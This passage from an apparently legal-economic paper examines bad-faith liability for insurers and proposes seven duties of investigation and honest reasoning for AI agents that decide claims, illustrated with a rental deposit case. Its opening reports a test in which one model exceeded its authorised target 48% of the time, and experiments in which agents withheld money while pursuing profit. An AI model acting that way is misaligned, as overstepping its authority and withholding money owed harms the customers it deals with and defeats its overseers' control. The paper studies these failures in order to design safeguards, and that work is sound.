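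A good record on refunds doesn't show that an agent will stay within its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol paid its customers, but in an OpenAI test of difficult or impossible tasks, run without the usual safeguards, it went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven, in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, where the agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. The customers were real, but a dispute over a snack in an AI company's office is very different from a dispute over an insurance claim for a damaged roof.

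A deployed claims agent would have different instructions and tools, and supervisors who reply to messages. The experiments can show that a model tends to withhold money when its goal is profit and nobody enforces the customer's rights. They cannot measure how often an insurer's agent wrongly refuses claims, and they do not distinguish well between an agent that fails to investigate and one that refuses to pay a claim it has identified as valid.

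A fairly simple experiment could separate those two faults. Suppose researchers give an agent 200 valid injury claims. For 100 of them, the surgeon's supporting opinion is already in the file. For the other 100, the file is silent on the cause of the injury, and the agent can get the opinion by sending the surgeon a message. Three invented results would call for different remedies:

| Refused with the opinion in the file | Refused with the opinion one message away | Likely fault |
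|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 | The agent often fails to ask |
| 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | The agent ignores or misreads favourable evidence, or is unwilling to pay |
| 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Neither fault is common |

An instruction to contact the surgeon could prevent up to 35 wrongful refusals in the first case but probably very few in the second, where the researchers would need to read the agent's explanations to see whether it had understood the opinion. Adding 100 invalid claims would show whether the agent avoids wrongful refusals by paying every claim. The researchers could then repeat the test with an instruction to keep payouts low and measure how many more valid claims the agent refuses.

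## Whether bad-faith liability changes insurers' conduct

American states began to allow tort suits for bad faith at different times, and some never did, so economists can compare how insurers behave with and without them. They have found fairly consistently that insurers pay more where policyholders can bring these suits. There is much less evidence that insurers also investigate claims better, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

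### Payments with and without liability

Most of the studies use data on closed car insurance claims from surveys by the Insurance Research Council, which insurers support. Researchers have concentrated on uninsured motorist cover, which lets policyholders claim on their own policy when an uninsured driver injures them.

Browne, Pryor and Puelz (2004), in *The Effect of Bad-Faith Laws on First-Party Insurance Claims Decisions*, compared thousands of uninsured and underinsured motorist claims from the 1992 survey, which covered more than 60 insurers. Fifteen of the states in the data did not recognise bad-faith suits. After adjusting for the severity of the injury, other tort laws and whether the claimant had a lawyer, they found that insurers paid more in states that recognised these suits, both for economic losses, such as medical bills, and for noneconomic ones, such as pain.

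The increase was larger for claimants without lawyers, which surprised the researchers. Lawyers may already get their clients close to full value, or insurers may raise their offers to discourage people from hiring a lawyer. Either way, liability seems to help people who are in no position to sue.

*First-Party Insurance Bad Faith Liability* (Tennyson and Warfel, 2008), which an insurers' trade association published, examined uninsured motorist claims from 1997. Payments were 12.4% higher in states with tort liability for bad faith than in other states, after adjusting for the accident, the injury and the claimant. The amounts that policyholders claimed did not differ significantly.

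Both studies compare states in a single year, so another difference between the states could explain the gap. For example, juries might be more generous in the states that adopted the tort, and insurers would then pay more there with or without it. *Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for "Bad Faith" Affect Insurance Settlements?* (Asmat and Tennyson, 2014) uses the dates of adoption to address this problem. It covers accidents in 42 states between 1972 and 1997, when courts in 27 states followed California's 1973 decision in *Gruenberg*.

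Asmat and Tennyson found that tort liability for bad faith raised settlements and made underpayment less likely, with little sign that the effect faded. They compared how payments changed in states that adopted the tort and states that did not. Suppose the average payment rises from $5,000 to $7,000 in a state that adopts it, and from $5,000 to $6,500 in a state that does not. Inflation and medical costs would have raised payments by about $1,500 anyway, which leaves $500 as the effect of the law.

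This is the best evidence that liability changes what insurers do. But it holds only if payments in the two groups of states would otherwise have moved together, and they may not have if the courts that adopted the tort were also expanding other rights to sue. The data are also old, ending in 1997, when programs like Colossus were still fairly new, and they cover injuries in car accidents, not house fires or unpaid refunds.

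### When California let outsiders sue

California provides a second test. Its Supreme Court gave injured third parties a right to sue insurers in *Royal Globe* in 1979 and took it away in *Moradi-Shalal* in 1988. RAND, a research organisation, studied the episode in *The Effects of Third-Party, Bad Faith Doctrine on Automobile Insurance Costs*. According to Tennyson and Warfel's account of that study in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal (2009), while the right existed, insurers paid 25% more on bodily injury claims in California than on similar claims elsewhere. People also filed more claims. Both trends reversed after the court ended the right, which makes coincidence less likely, because any other cause would have had to rise and fall in the same years.

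In *The effects of state legal environments on automobile insurance claims and compensation*, Richman and Tennyson (2022) found that after *Royal Globe*, people with only minor strain injuries claimed larger losses and received more money. These claimants were also more likely to have a lawyer, and insurers were less likely to examine their claims closely.

Those results count against extending a duty of investigation to the people an AI agent deals with on its user's behalf. *Royal Globe* gave third-party claimants a right to sue the insurer, and insurers seem to have responded by investigating claims less. An insurer can reduce its risk of a lawsuit by investigating properly, but paying a small claim is often cheaper.

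### Higher payments and better investigations

A rise in payments could come from either response. Suppose an insurer receives a batch of claims for $10,000 each. Half the claimants lost that much, and the other half lost $6,000 and inflated their claims. The insurer can't tell them apart without investigating, so it offers everyone $8,000.

| | Paid on an honest claim | Paid on a padded claim | Average payment |
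|---|---|---|---|
| Before liability | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| After, if the insurer investigates better | $10,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 |
| After, if it just raises every offer | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

The average payment rises by 12.5% whether the insurer investigates better or only raises its offers, about the same as the 12.4% that Tennyson and Warfel measured. With better investigation, honest claimants get everything they are owed and the insurer pays no more than before on padded claims. If the insurer only raises its offers, half of the extra money goes to people who were already overpaid. Settlement data record what people claimed and received, but not what they actually lost, so the 12.4% rise could have come from either response.

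Tennyson and Warfel therefore also looked at how insurers had handled the claims. Their Connecticut Insurance Law Journal article uses 5,338 uninsured motorist claims that insurers closed with a payment in 1997. It covers medical audits, in which a nurse usually reviews the treatment and bills on paper, and independent medical examinations, in which a doctor the insurer chooses examines the policyholder. It also counts features that claims staff treat as possible signs of fraud.

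| Share of paid claims with | Tort suits allowed | Contract or statutory suits only | No private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent medical examination | 4.3% | 12.0% | 26.3% |
| A medical audit | 39.5% | 30.5% | 26.1% |
| No visible injury at the scene | 69.9% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| A sprain as the worst injury | 69.0% | 61.2% | 58.6% |

Tennyson and Warfel conclude that the threat of tort damages discourages insurers from investigating claims and leads them to pay doubtful ones. A policyholder could later describe an examination, but not a paper audit, as a delaying tactic, because an examination takes time and requires the policyholder's cooperation. Nearly all the additional audits in tort states were in-house, and Tennyson and Warfel suspect insurers were building records to defend themselves in court.

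Caution is warranted here because the figures in the table are plain averages, without the adjustments behind the 12.4%, and the last column rests on only 346 claims, or about 90 examinations. The data also leave out refused claims, although bad-faith law is mainly supposed to prevent wrongful refusals.

The signs of fraud are also ambiguous. If insurers used to refuse to pay honest claimants who had sprains and no visible injuries, and liability made them stop, the share of paid claims with those features would rise. Reagan Wilson's claim would have looked weak by these signs, but her insurer eventually paid it in full.

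It is also unclear whether fewer medical examinations mean worse investigation. An insurer can use an examination to learn the truth, as 21st Century eventually did in *Wilson*, or to get an opinion that justifies refusing the claim. A low rate would be an improvement if insurers had given up only the second kind. The data include the number of examinations, but not why insurers asked for them or whether anyone telephoned the treating doctor, as the court wanted in *Egan*.

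The audits are probably the most useful warning for a process standard. If Tennyson and Warfel have interpreted them correctly, insurers facing heavier liability took more steps that leave a record and fewer that might lead to a dispute. An AI agent can produce records far more easily than a nurse can.

### Sykes's case for refusing suspicious claims

The legal scholar Alan Sykes argued in 1996 that bad-faith liability can do more harm than the conduct it is meant to prevent. As Tennyson and Warfel explain it, further investigation cannot settle some disputes, because the facts are unobtainable or too expensive to find. An insurer that suspects fraud in such a case may do best to refuse some of these claims and see who sues, because suing is expensive and people with invented claims are more likely to give up. Some honest policyholders suffer, but policyholders as a group pay lower premiums.

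Suppose an insurer has 100 suspicious claims for $10,000 each, of which 50 are invented. Suing costs a claimant $3,000. An honest claimant has an 80% chance of winning and a dishonest one has a 10% chance. If winners receive only the $10,000, an honest claimant expects $8,000 from a lawsuit and sues, while a dishonest one expects $1,000 and drops the claim. An insurer that denies all 100 claims therefore pays 40 on average and saves $600,000, before its own legal costs.

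Of that saving, $500,000 comes from invented claims and $100,000 from the ten honest claimants who lose in court. The honest claimants also spend $150,000 on lawyers, so the refusals cost them $250,000 altogether, and the insurer has no reason to care. Tennyson and Warfel reply to Sykes that the threat of extra damages makes the insurer count what its refusals cost honest people, and also deters it from refusing claims it knows are good.

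How well this works depends on the size of the damages:

| Extra damages for each winner | What dishonest claimants do if refused | Insurer's cost of refusing all 100 | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drop their claims | $400,000 | Refuse |
| $6,250 | Drop their claims | $650,000 | Refuse |
| $40,000 | Sue | $2,250,000 | Pay all 100, for $1,000,000 |

Extra damages of $6,250 exactly make up honest claimants' loss on average, and the insurer can still screen out fraud. If the extra damages are $40,000, a dishonest claimant's 10% chance of winning is worth $5,000, so even dishonest claimants would sue, and the insurer would pay everyone. Tennyson and Warfel share Sykes's worry about damages that large and prefer laws like Maryland's 2007 statute, which capped damages at the policy limit, capped recoverable legal fees at a third of the actual damages, and did not allow punitive damages.

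Sykes also doubted that judges can tell a cheating insurer from one that honestly disagrees with a claimant. He found cases in which courts punished insurers for reasonably suspecting fraud or for reading a policy strictly, and concluded that "the remedy may be worse than the problem". These cases show that courts make mistakes, but not how often, because people rarely litigate refusals that everyone accepts as fair.

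Sykes's screening argument is also compatible with a duty to investigate, because it applies only where more investigation would not help. Mutual could have resolved its doubts about Michael Egan with a telephone call. A rule could punish insurers for skipping such calls but let them refuse a claim that still looked suspicious afterwards. That rule would keep most of the screening Sykes wanted to protect.

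Competition alone does not seem to be enough to make insurers treat claimants fairly. Tennyson and Warfel describe how several companies in the Unum group, which sold disability insurance, replaced a "claims payment philosophy" with a "claims management philosophy" in 1993. Many bad-faith lawsuits followed, then two regulatory investigations. Unum paid a $15 million fine without admitting a violation and agreed to reassess some of the claims it had refused. The example also counts somewhat against liability, because many states already allowed tort suits when Unum changed its practices.

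### What liability costs

If insurers pay more on claims, they may eventually charge their customers more. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* used a survey of household spending and found that bad-faith reform had no measurable effect on what people spend on car insurance. But spending fell by 12% after states repealed no-fault insurance, under which people claim for injuries on their own policies regardless of who caused the accident. The effect of bad-faith reform could be too small to detect. If uninsured motorist claims were 5% of an insurer's costs, paying 12.4% more on them would add only about 0.6% to the total.

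Suits over outsiders' claims may be more expensive, since bodily injury liability is a larger part of car insurance. The Insurance Research Council's *Third-Party Bad Faith in Florida's Automobile Insurance System* (2014) calls the burden of such suits in Florida heavy, though the council depends on insurers for support. A notice requirement in Florida's statute could limit the cost. As the Florida Senate described it in 2012, a claimant had to give 60 days' written notice before suing, and the insurer could use that time to pay or correct the problem.

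A new standard also causes litigation while people work out what it means. In *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure*, Asmat and Tennyson (2016) used claims from 1977, 1987 and 1997 to study disputes that went to court. In the first states to adopt the bad-faith tort, the likelihood that a lawsuit reached trial rose by over 20% in the early years, relative to states without the tort. By 1997, it was more than 10% lower than in states without the tort.

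Their explanation is that the two sides settle when they roughly agree on what a court would do. Suppose a win is worth $50,000 and a trial costs each side $5,000. If the policyholder expects a 70% chance of winning, she will accept no less than $30,000. If the insurer puts her chance at 40%, it will offer no more than $25,000, and they go to trial. Once earlier cases have clarified the law, the two estimates might be 55% and 50%. She would then accept as little as $22,500 and the insurer would pay up to $30,000, so they could settle.

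A vague duty for AI agents to "deliberate reasonably" would probably go through the same expensive early period, which might last longer because courts would have few comparable cases and the software would keep changing. Specific duties, such as contacting the treating doctor when the cause of an injury is missing from the file, would give the two sides less to dispute.

### From the company to its agent

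Liability affects an AI agent only indirectly. A company pays the judgment, and its staff may then change the agent's instructions, tools or underlying model. If they don't, the agent will keep handling claims the same way.

For liability to change conduct, the company that uses the agent therefore has to bear the cost. If its software vendor or an insurance policy covers the damages, the company has less reason to change anything. The company also has to be able to make the change. An insurer that licenses a claims agent can usually rewrite the agent's instructions and decide which refusals go to a person, but only the vendor may be able to stop the software from dropping long attachments. In that case, liability works only if the insurer can pass the cost on to the vendor or switch to another one.

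When an insurer does respond to liability, software makes the response faster and more uniform. An insurer with 2,000 adjusters has to retrain them and hope that they comply, whereas one new instruction can change how an agent handles every claim. The instruction could require better investigation or introduce a bad shortcut. For example, an insurer might tell its agent to approve any claim under $5,000 if the policyholder mentions a lawyer, which policyholders would soon learn to do. Payments would rise and lawsuits would fall, so liability would appear to have worked, but the agent would still not read the plumber's report.

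Schwarcz suggests that stronger rules on procedural bad faith might lead insurers to keep people meaningfully responsible for refusals and to explain those refusals clearly. Judging by the payment studies, insurers would probably respond in some way, but the in-house audits suggest that the response could be mostly extra sign-offs.

Companies can test whether a change has made an AI agent more careful or only more generous, which economists could not determine about insurers from settlement surveys. An insurer could run old claims with known outcomes through the agent before and after the change. If the agent then pays more of the invalid claims as well as the valid ones, it has become more generous but not more careful.

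## Minimum duties for an AI agent, with a worked case

A company needs to decide what careful conduct is before it can test whether its agent has become more careful. The seven duties proposed here apply court decisions and claims rules for insurers, by analogy, to AI agents in other businesses. No court, legislature or regulator has adopted them in this form.

These duties apply when an agent decides an existing claim under a contract or statute, such as one for a refund, an unpaid invoice or a deposit. They do not apply to bargaining over a new deal, where the agent owes the other side only honesty. The remedy for a breach could be as modest as the one in *Coventry*, a proper decision plus whatever the counterparty spent on the investigation the agent should have done.

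### A dent and a $2,400 deposit

Suppose a firm rents out camper vans and takes a $2,400 deposit on each. A customer returns one with a dented rear door. The contract makes customers pay for damage they cause, and a garage estimates the repair at $2,600. The firm's AI agent has photographs of the dent from the return inspection and is allowed to keep the whole deposit. An outside company photographed the van before this rental began and charges $15 to retrieve the pictures. In past disputes, one retrieval in five showed that the damage was already there.

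The pictures are worth nothing to a firm that counts only its own money. If they show an undamaged door, the firm keeps a deposit it would have kept anyway, and if they show the dent, it has to give back $2,400. The customer has a 20% chance of avoiding a wrongful loss if the agent checks them, which is worth 0.2 × $2,400 = $480 on average. Equal consideration means counting that loss as if the firm would suffer it, and giving the firm no credit for keeping money it owes. The $15 check then prevents an average loss of $480, so the agent must make it.

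The general rule is to make a check when

cost of the check < probability × stake,

where the probability is the chance that the check will show the adverse decision to be wrong, and the stake is what the counterparty would otherwise lose. No court uses this formula to judge an insurer's investigation. It resembles a test for negligence that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm.

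The rule also tells the agent when to stop. Suppose the earlier pictures turn out to be too blurred to settle anything:

| Next check | Cost | Chance of clearing the customer | Worth to the customer | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the earlier photographs | $15 | 20% | $480 | Yes |
| Ask the garage to look for old rust in the dent | $60 | 10% | $240 | Yes |
| Hire an engineer to work out what hit the door | $900 | 5% | $120 | No |

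If the earlier pictures had clearly shown an undamaged door, the agent could have skipped the other two checks and kept the deposit.

An agent that assumes this probability is zero never has to check anything, so the firm should estimate it from its own records, including a random sample of disputes in which it retrieves the pictures whatever the agent expects to find. The estimate rarely needs to be precise when a check is cheap. For example, the $15 retrieval is required unless its chance of clearing the customer is below about 0.6% ($15 ÷ $2,400). A firm with no records could by default make any relevant check that costs less than 1% of the stake, which is $24 here.

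When deciding whether to inquire further, the agent should count any burden on the counterparty. In *Wilson*, the California Supreme Court noted the insurer's point that, under state regulations, an insurer should request an independent medical examination only when it believes one is reasonably necessary. More can also be at stake than the sum in dispute, for example if the customer needs the deposit to pay rent.

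### The seven duties

Before it keeps the deposit, the agent must investigate every fact on which the decision depends. This requirement comes from the duty of reasonable investigation in Model 900, the NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997). Here the agent needs to know whether the door is dented, whether the dent is new, what the repair costs and what the contract makes the customer pay. The return photographs show only whether the door is dented. If the agent sends the notice without investigating the other three facts, it breaches the duty, and offering an appeal does not cure the breach because so few people appeal.

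The agent must also look for evidence that supports the customer. The closest existing text is the California Code of Regulations' *Duty to Conduct Investigation; Duty of Good Faith*, which governs workers' compensation claims. A claims administrator may not limit the investigation to preparing defences, and must gather relevant information "whether that information requires or excuses benefit payment". The administrator must investigate even though the worker has the burden of proof at a later hearing. Employers buy this insurance, so the rule protects people who are not policyholders. This makes it a precedent for extending the duty beyond the insurance contract, although van rental is very different from a compulsory scheme for injured workers.

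The same regulation requires an administrator to consider benefits the worker has not claimed if the nature of the claim suggests they are due. Likewise, if the rental contract caps the customer's liability at $500, the agent must apply the cap even if the customer has only disputed the dent. The firm breaches this duty if the agent skips a check that it knew or should have known about and that was worth doing under the formula.

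Suppose the customer sends a photograph from the day of collection showing a dark mark on the door. The agent must address the photograph, as the insurer in *Wilson* should have addressed Southern's opinion. It could reply that the mark is well below the dent. The agent breaches its duty if its decision omits the photograph or dismisses it for a reason that nothing in the file supports.

An agent must also stay within its competence or refer the case to someone who can decide it. At oral argument in *Wilson*, the insurer's lawyer traced Le's diagnosis of disc disease to a line in the scan report about a mild sideways curve of the spine. The court found no medical basis for treating the two conditions as the same. A current AI model may know more medicine than Le did, so tests of the particular task should be the measure of its competence. If the van agent can tell old dents from new ones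 only 60% of the time, it should ask the garage. An agent breaches this duty if it decides a question on which it has tested badly or has not been tested.

The reasons an agent gives must be true and specific. Model 900 requires insurers to explain denials and forbids them to knowingly misrepresent relevant facts to claimants. The notice to the customer should identify the damage, the evidence, the contract term and the amount. The agent breaches this duty if it writes that "inspection photographs confirm you caused this damage" when it has seen only the return photographs, even if the earlier photographs would have confirmed it.

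The agent must decide in time, as Model 900 and state deadlines require of insurers. For a deposit, the firm could allow 15 days and explain any extension. The agent breaches this duty if it holds the money while no inquiry is under way, but it may decide in four seconds if it already has the evidence. Sometimes it is fair to pay before the dispute is resolved. Schwarcz cites *Silberg*, a 1974 California case in which a health insurer acted in bad faith by withholding an initial payment during a dispute over workers' compensation, although it could have recovered the money afterwards.

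Finally, the agent must reopen the case when new facts arrive. The workers' compensation regulation requires the administrator to investigate further if it receives information that an earlier inquiry did not cover and that might affect what the worker is owed. If the previous renter later admits to having dented the door, the agent has to reconsider, even if the customer has stopped writing. The agent breaches this duty if it sends an automatic reply upholding the decision without opening the new evidence.

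### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

The deployer is the company that puts the agent to work, here the rental firm. It owes all seven duties to the customer, because it has the contract and keeps the money. Meeting them also depends on features that only the software's developer may be able to build:

| Duty | What the agent's design must provide | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
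| Inquire first | A block on adverse notices until the file covers each necessary fact | List the facts that each type of decision depends on |
| Look for the other side's evidence | Tools to search for and request records | Give access to the earlier photographs and pay the $15 |
| Answer contrary evidence | A warning when it cannot process an attachment | Set no limits that cut files short |
| Stay within competence | A way to stop and refer a case | Test the agent, and give staff time and authority to decide |
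| Give true reasons | A link from each reason to an item in the file | Remove template letters that describe checks nobody made |
| Decide in time | A record of dates and pending inquiries | Set deadlines and fund the work |
| Reopen | A way to recognise evidence it has not considered | Keep a channel open and return money promptly |

A firm that buys an agent without these features is still responsible for it, just as an insurer is responsible for its contractors. The deployer also carries much of the duty to keep the agent within its competence, because a referral is useless if nobody answers it.

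Yao would often place liability on the developer instead. In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an agent for a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and the agent agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The user had authorised the aim but not the means, so Yao argues that a developer or deployer that set no spending limits may be at fault. That reasoning fits the deposit case less well, because the rental firm wants to keep deposits, profits when it does, and decides whether to pay for the photographs.

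Yao's proposal about records is easier to apply here. If logs are missing or incomplete, a court could draw an unfavourable conclusion about whoever controlled the logging. A customer cannot prove that the agent never opened a photograph, so without such a rule the firm would benefit from keeping no record.

### Small fees, suspected fraud and bargaining

The formula seems to leave small claims unprotected. Suppose the firm also charges $5 for returning a van without a full tank, 40,000 times a year. Even if one charge in five is wrong, a $15 check prevents an average loss of only $1, so the formula doesn't require the agent to check each charge that way.

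However, the same fault may affect thousands of customers. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the agent misreads a common type of fuel gauge, which would make a fifth of all charges wrong. If it does, customers lose 40,000 × 0.2 × $5 = $40,000 a year. Checking 200 charges at random would cost $3,000 and almost certainly reveal the problem, so the sample is worth 0.25 × $40,000 = $10,000. The deployer should therefore check the process, even though no single charge justifies a check. Checking every charge would also become mandatory if it were cheap enough, for example if the agent could compare two stored gauge photographs for five cents.

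Penalties also need to grow with the number of claims. Model 900 caps ordinary fines at $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total, or $250,000 in total if the insurer acted flagrantly. A company that wrongly took $5 from each of 200,000 people would gain $1 million, so a legislature that copied those caps would let the company keep most of that money unless the law also required refunds.

An insurer that suspects fraud still has a duty to investigate. The California Department of Insurance's *SIU Training Compliance*, material for insurers' fraud investigators, distinguishes red flags from evidence that supports a reasonable belief in fraud. For example, a policy bought within days of the loss is a red flag, while photographs from a previous insurer showing the same damage can support a reasonable belief. The California Code of Regulations' *Investigating Suspected Insurance Fraud* also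 requires investigations to include a thorough analysis of the file and interviews with potential witnesses.

Two earlier deposit disputes by the van customer would be a red flag. They might reduce the chance that the old pictures clear the customer from 20% to 5%, but the pictures would still be worth $120, eight times their cost. A "collection day" photograph taken after the van's return would be much stronger evidence against the customer. The agent may keep its methods of detecting forgery secret from the customer, but not from an examiner. Accusing someone too readily can be expensive. Schwarcz cites *Riley v. Travelers*, in which Connecticut's Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that an insurer owed $1.5 million to a homeowner it had accused of trying to burn down his house, although a fire official had concluded that the fire was accidental.

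An agent need not disclose everything when it bargains, because that would make it a poor negotiator. Suppose the garage's final bill is $900, and a manager has told the agent that it may return up to $1,800 to avoid a dispute. The agent can keep the $1,800 figure to itself, but it can't pretend that the bill was $2,600. It must return $1,500 immediately, because the firm has no claim to more than $900. Model 900 similarly treats insurers as acting unfairly if they don't attempt a prompt settlement once liability is reasonably clear, or if they force people to sue by offering them far too little. The two sides may bargain over the remaining $900 if the evidence leaves real doubt about who dented the door.

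The customer might also use an AI agent. The firm's agent could reasonably start by requesting the customer's own photographs, which cost the firm nothing. But if the customer's agent doesn't reply, the firm's agent still has to retrieve the earlier photographs, just as the attorney's silence in *Wilson* did not settle whether the insurer had acted in good faith. The customer's agent might instead send too many messages. An agent that can write 300 objections in an hour could keep any decision open indefinitely, so the duty to reopen should cover only information that is new and might change the result. The firm should not exhaust the customer with paperwork either. Model 900's list of unfair practices includes delaying a claim by demanding substantially the same information twice, and a customer without an agent would find such demands especially hard to meet.

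### A checklist or a reasonableness test

A fixed checklist for van deposits might require the return photographs, the earlier photographs, the contract, the repair bill and the customer's account. A developer could build it, a customer could understand it, and the firm would know in advance what the law required, as Justice Hecht wanted for insurers.

The checklist does not suit every case. If the customer admits reversing into a post, retrieving the earlier pictures wastes $15. If the customer instead says an employee pointed out the dent at collection, the obvious step is to ask the employee, which is not on the list. The court in *Wilson* declined to set a general rule for much the same reason. A checklist also encourages recording steps over taking useful ones, as with the insurer whose adjusters could log three contact attempts within an hour.

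A reasonableness test covers both situations but gives a developer little specific to implement. Conventional software needs explicit rules, but a language model can follow an instruction such as "look for anything likely to show that the customer is right". The shop experiments did not test an instruction like this, so it is uncertain how reliably a model would follow it, and reliability may vary between models.

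The checklist and the cost formula work better together. The checklist would be a minimum, which the agent could cut short only when the file already contained an indisputable ground for its decision. The formula would determine which further checks to make. Completing the checklist would create a presumption that the firm had acted reasonably, which the customer could rebut by pointing to a worthwhile check the agent had missed, such as asking the employee. This gives firms less certainty than a safe harbour, but a court could still dispose of many weak cases early because the customer would have to name the missing check. A regulator should approve the checklist, since a firm writing its own would be tempted to leave out the steps that cost it deposits.

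### More computation and more evidence

If the agent spent $15 on computation instead of on the old photographs, it could examine the return pictures thoroughly, write 50 pages of reasoning and argue both sides, but it still would not learn what the door looked like before the rental. The duties therefore require the agent to obtain particular evidence and respond to it, rather than to use a minimum number of tokens or seconds.

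Computation does matter when the evidence is already in the file but takes work to use. If the firm holds 400 photographs from previous rentals, searching them is a check like any other, and the cost of computing goes on the left side of the formula. A firm that makes its agent stop after 20 photographs to save a few cents would be in breach if the relevant one is probably among the other 380. After that search, more reasoning may not help. Opus 4.8, for example, earned less at its highest setting.

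Running the agent several times can show that its conclusion is uncertain. If it blames the customer in six runs out of ten, a person should probably review the case. Agreement across all ten runs would still be weak evidence that the customer was at fault, because every run lacked the same photographs.

### Technical proposals for recording review and escalation

Yao points out that the programming agents Claude Code and Codex can already pause for approval before certain actions, such as running commands or using the network. These controls address technical risks, but withholding a deposit may only involve a routine update to a payment record, so software that checks for dangerous commands could allow it. Yao's confirmation step would cover this case, though Yao acknowledges that people may get used to such requests and that experiments need to test this.

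Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a shared format for recording work that people and agents do together. It is still a draft, with two working implementations. Several of its records match the proposed duties:

- An agent can formally abstain or escalate a case, so that a decision not to decide looks different from a crash or a missed deadline.
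- A reviewer who changes the agent's output records the change and the reason, and can mark whether it refines the same decision or substitutes a different one.
- An agent can ask a person a short question with a deadline and a default answer.

If the van agent asks the depot about the dent and withholds the deposit unless it hears back, a clerk's failure to reply would cost the customer $2,400. Under the proposed duties, the agent's default would have to be to release the money or refer the case.

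The draft also includes a sample policy for how closely a person should review an agent's work. Critical tasks get a full review, as does any result in which the agent's stated confidence is below 70%. A result between 70% and 85% gets a spot check, and one above that may go unchecked. This policy would work badly for the deposit. From the return photographs alone, the agent might be 95% confident that the customer caused the dent, because it had not looked at the earlier ones. Shahid and colleagues offer the policy only as an example and do not claim that a model's stated confidence is accurate. It would be better to require a review when a required piece of evidence is missing.

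In one illustration, a motorist reporting a crash mentions that they were on the way to a parent's funeral. The agent flags the bereavement, which sends the claim to a senior handler within four hours, whatever its size. The handler also corrects the agent's mistake about which damage predated the crash, the same question as in the deposit case. An escalation rule can therefore account for hardship that a formula based on the sum in dispute would miss.

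CHAP deliberately does not define what evidence is sufficient, so a deployer would have to add the duties. Its designers also state that it cannot protect against an agent that invents a citation or a person who approves a document without reading it. A complete record could show that at 3:14 p.m. a clerk approved keeping the deposit and gave a reason, but not whether the clerk had looked at the door.

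## How compliance could be audited

State insurance regulators already check how companies handle claims through inspections called market conduct examinations. Examiners read a sample of claim files and compare what the insurer did with what the law requires. They could read an AI agent's files the same way. They could also run the same claim again with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human adjuster.

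### One recent examination

After the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025, homeowners in Los Angeles County complained about how State Farm General was handling their claims. The California Department of Insurance's *Website Published Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination* (2026) sets out what examiners found in 220 of the company's files. They drew these at random from four groups: 70 open claims, 70 closed claims, 70 smoke and ash claims, and 10 in which the customer had complained directly to the company. They alleged 398 violations, including these:

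| Alleged violation | Number |
|---|---|
| No written update every 30 days on an undecided claim, or a late one | 79 |
| Cheques that named the wrong people or left someone out | 41 |
| No written reasons for a denial | 24 |
| No decision within 40 days of proof of the claim | 18 |
| No thorough, fair and objective investigation | 18 |
| A file too thin for an examiner to reconstruct events | 3 |

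The violations were in 114 of the 220 files, or 52%, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California cracks down on State Farm* (2026). When the department adopted the report in May 2026, no court or hearing officer had tested the allegations. State Farm accepted many of them as unintentional oversights by its claim handlers but denied that several groups of them were unfair practices under the state's Insurance Code.

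At least 211 of the 398 alleged violations concern late, missing or incorrect notices, replies, decisions and payments. Software with a calendar and up-to-date templates could avoid nearly all of these. If State Farm replaced its adjusters with such software, examiners might find half as many violations next time, even if the investigations were no better.

The 18 alleged failures to investigate are closest to the duties proposed for AI agents. They are also harder to detect than a missing letter, which an examiner can spot by reading the file. To detect a failure to investigate, the examiner has to think of a step the adjuster should have taken, such as a telephone call.

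### The 7% benchmark

Under Model 900, most careless violations count only if they are frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. In the 2017 edition of the NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook*, an error rate above 7% in claims handling, or above 10% in other practices, creates a presumption of a general business practice. The handbook strongly encourages states to use these figures unless their own case law sets another standard. In a state like California, where a single knowing violation can be enough, the error rate indicates how many violations there probably were.

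Examiners work in two stages. For an insurer with 10,000 claims or more, they start with 109 files and usually stop if they find three errors or fewer. If they find four, they need a larger sample, because the first is too small to prove that the true error rate is above 7%. An insurer with a true error rate of 4% would fail the first stage about 64% of the time, so failing it is, by itself, only weak evidence of a rate above 7%.

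The 7% benchmark suits late letters better than careless refusals. If an agent refuses 100,000 claims and skips a necessary inquiry in 7% of them, 7,000 people lose the investigation they were owed. Some tolerance is reasonable for human lapses, which training can reduce but not eliminate. But if an agent skips the same step whenever it receives a certain kind of document, the company may be able to fix the fault for all claims at once. A regulator could therefore require the company to correct any repeatable fault, whatever the overall error rate.

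### What the NAIC's AI questionnaire adds

A claim file may not show which decisions software made. The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which some states have been testing, could help examiners find out. Under the NAIC's August draft, an insurer reports how many AI models it uses in claims that directly affect consumers, with generative and agentic models in a separate column. For each high-risk model, the insurer describes the model's limitations, how it tested the model and when it last did so. The insurer also states whether a person is involved, how it finds errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

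Most of the answers are the insurer's own descriptions. The insurer also sets the criteria for high-risk models, and the draft does not specifically cover whether a system looks for missing evidence before it refuses a claim. Some pilot states used the supplement in examinations they had already planned, which lets examiners compare the answers with claim files. Others sent it as a separate questionnaire. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported heavy criticism from trade groups before the pilot began.

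The inventory of models may be the most useful part, because an examiner can use it to define a precise group of decisions to sample, such as every refusal that one version of a claims agent issued between March and June.

### How many files an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor selects *n* refusals at random and finds no breach of duty in any of them. If the true breach rate were *p*, each file would have a 1 − *p* chance of being clean, and the chance that all of them were clean would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* once

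(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

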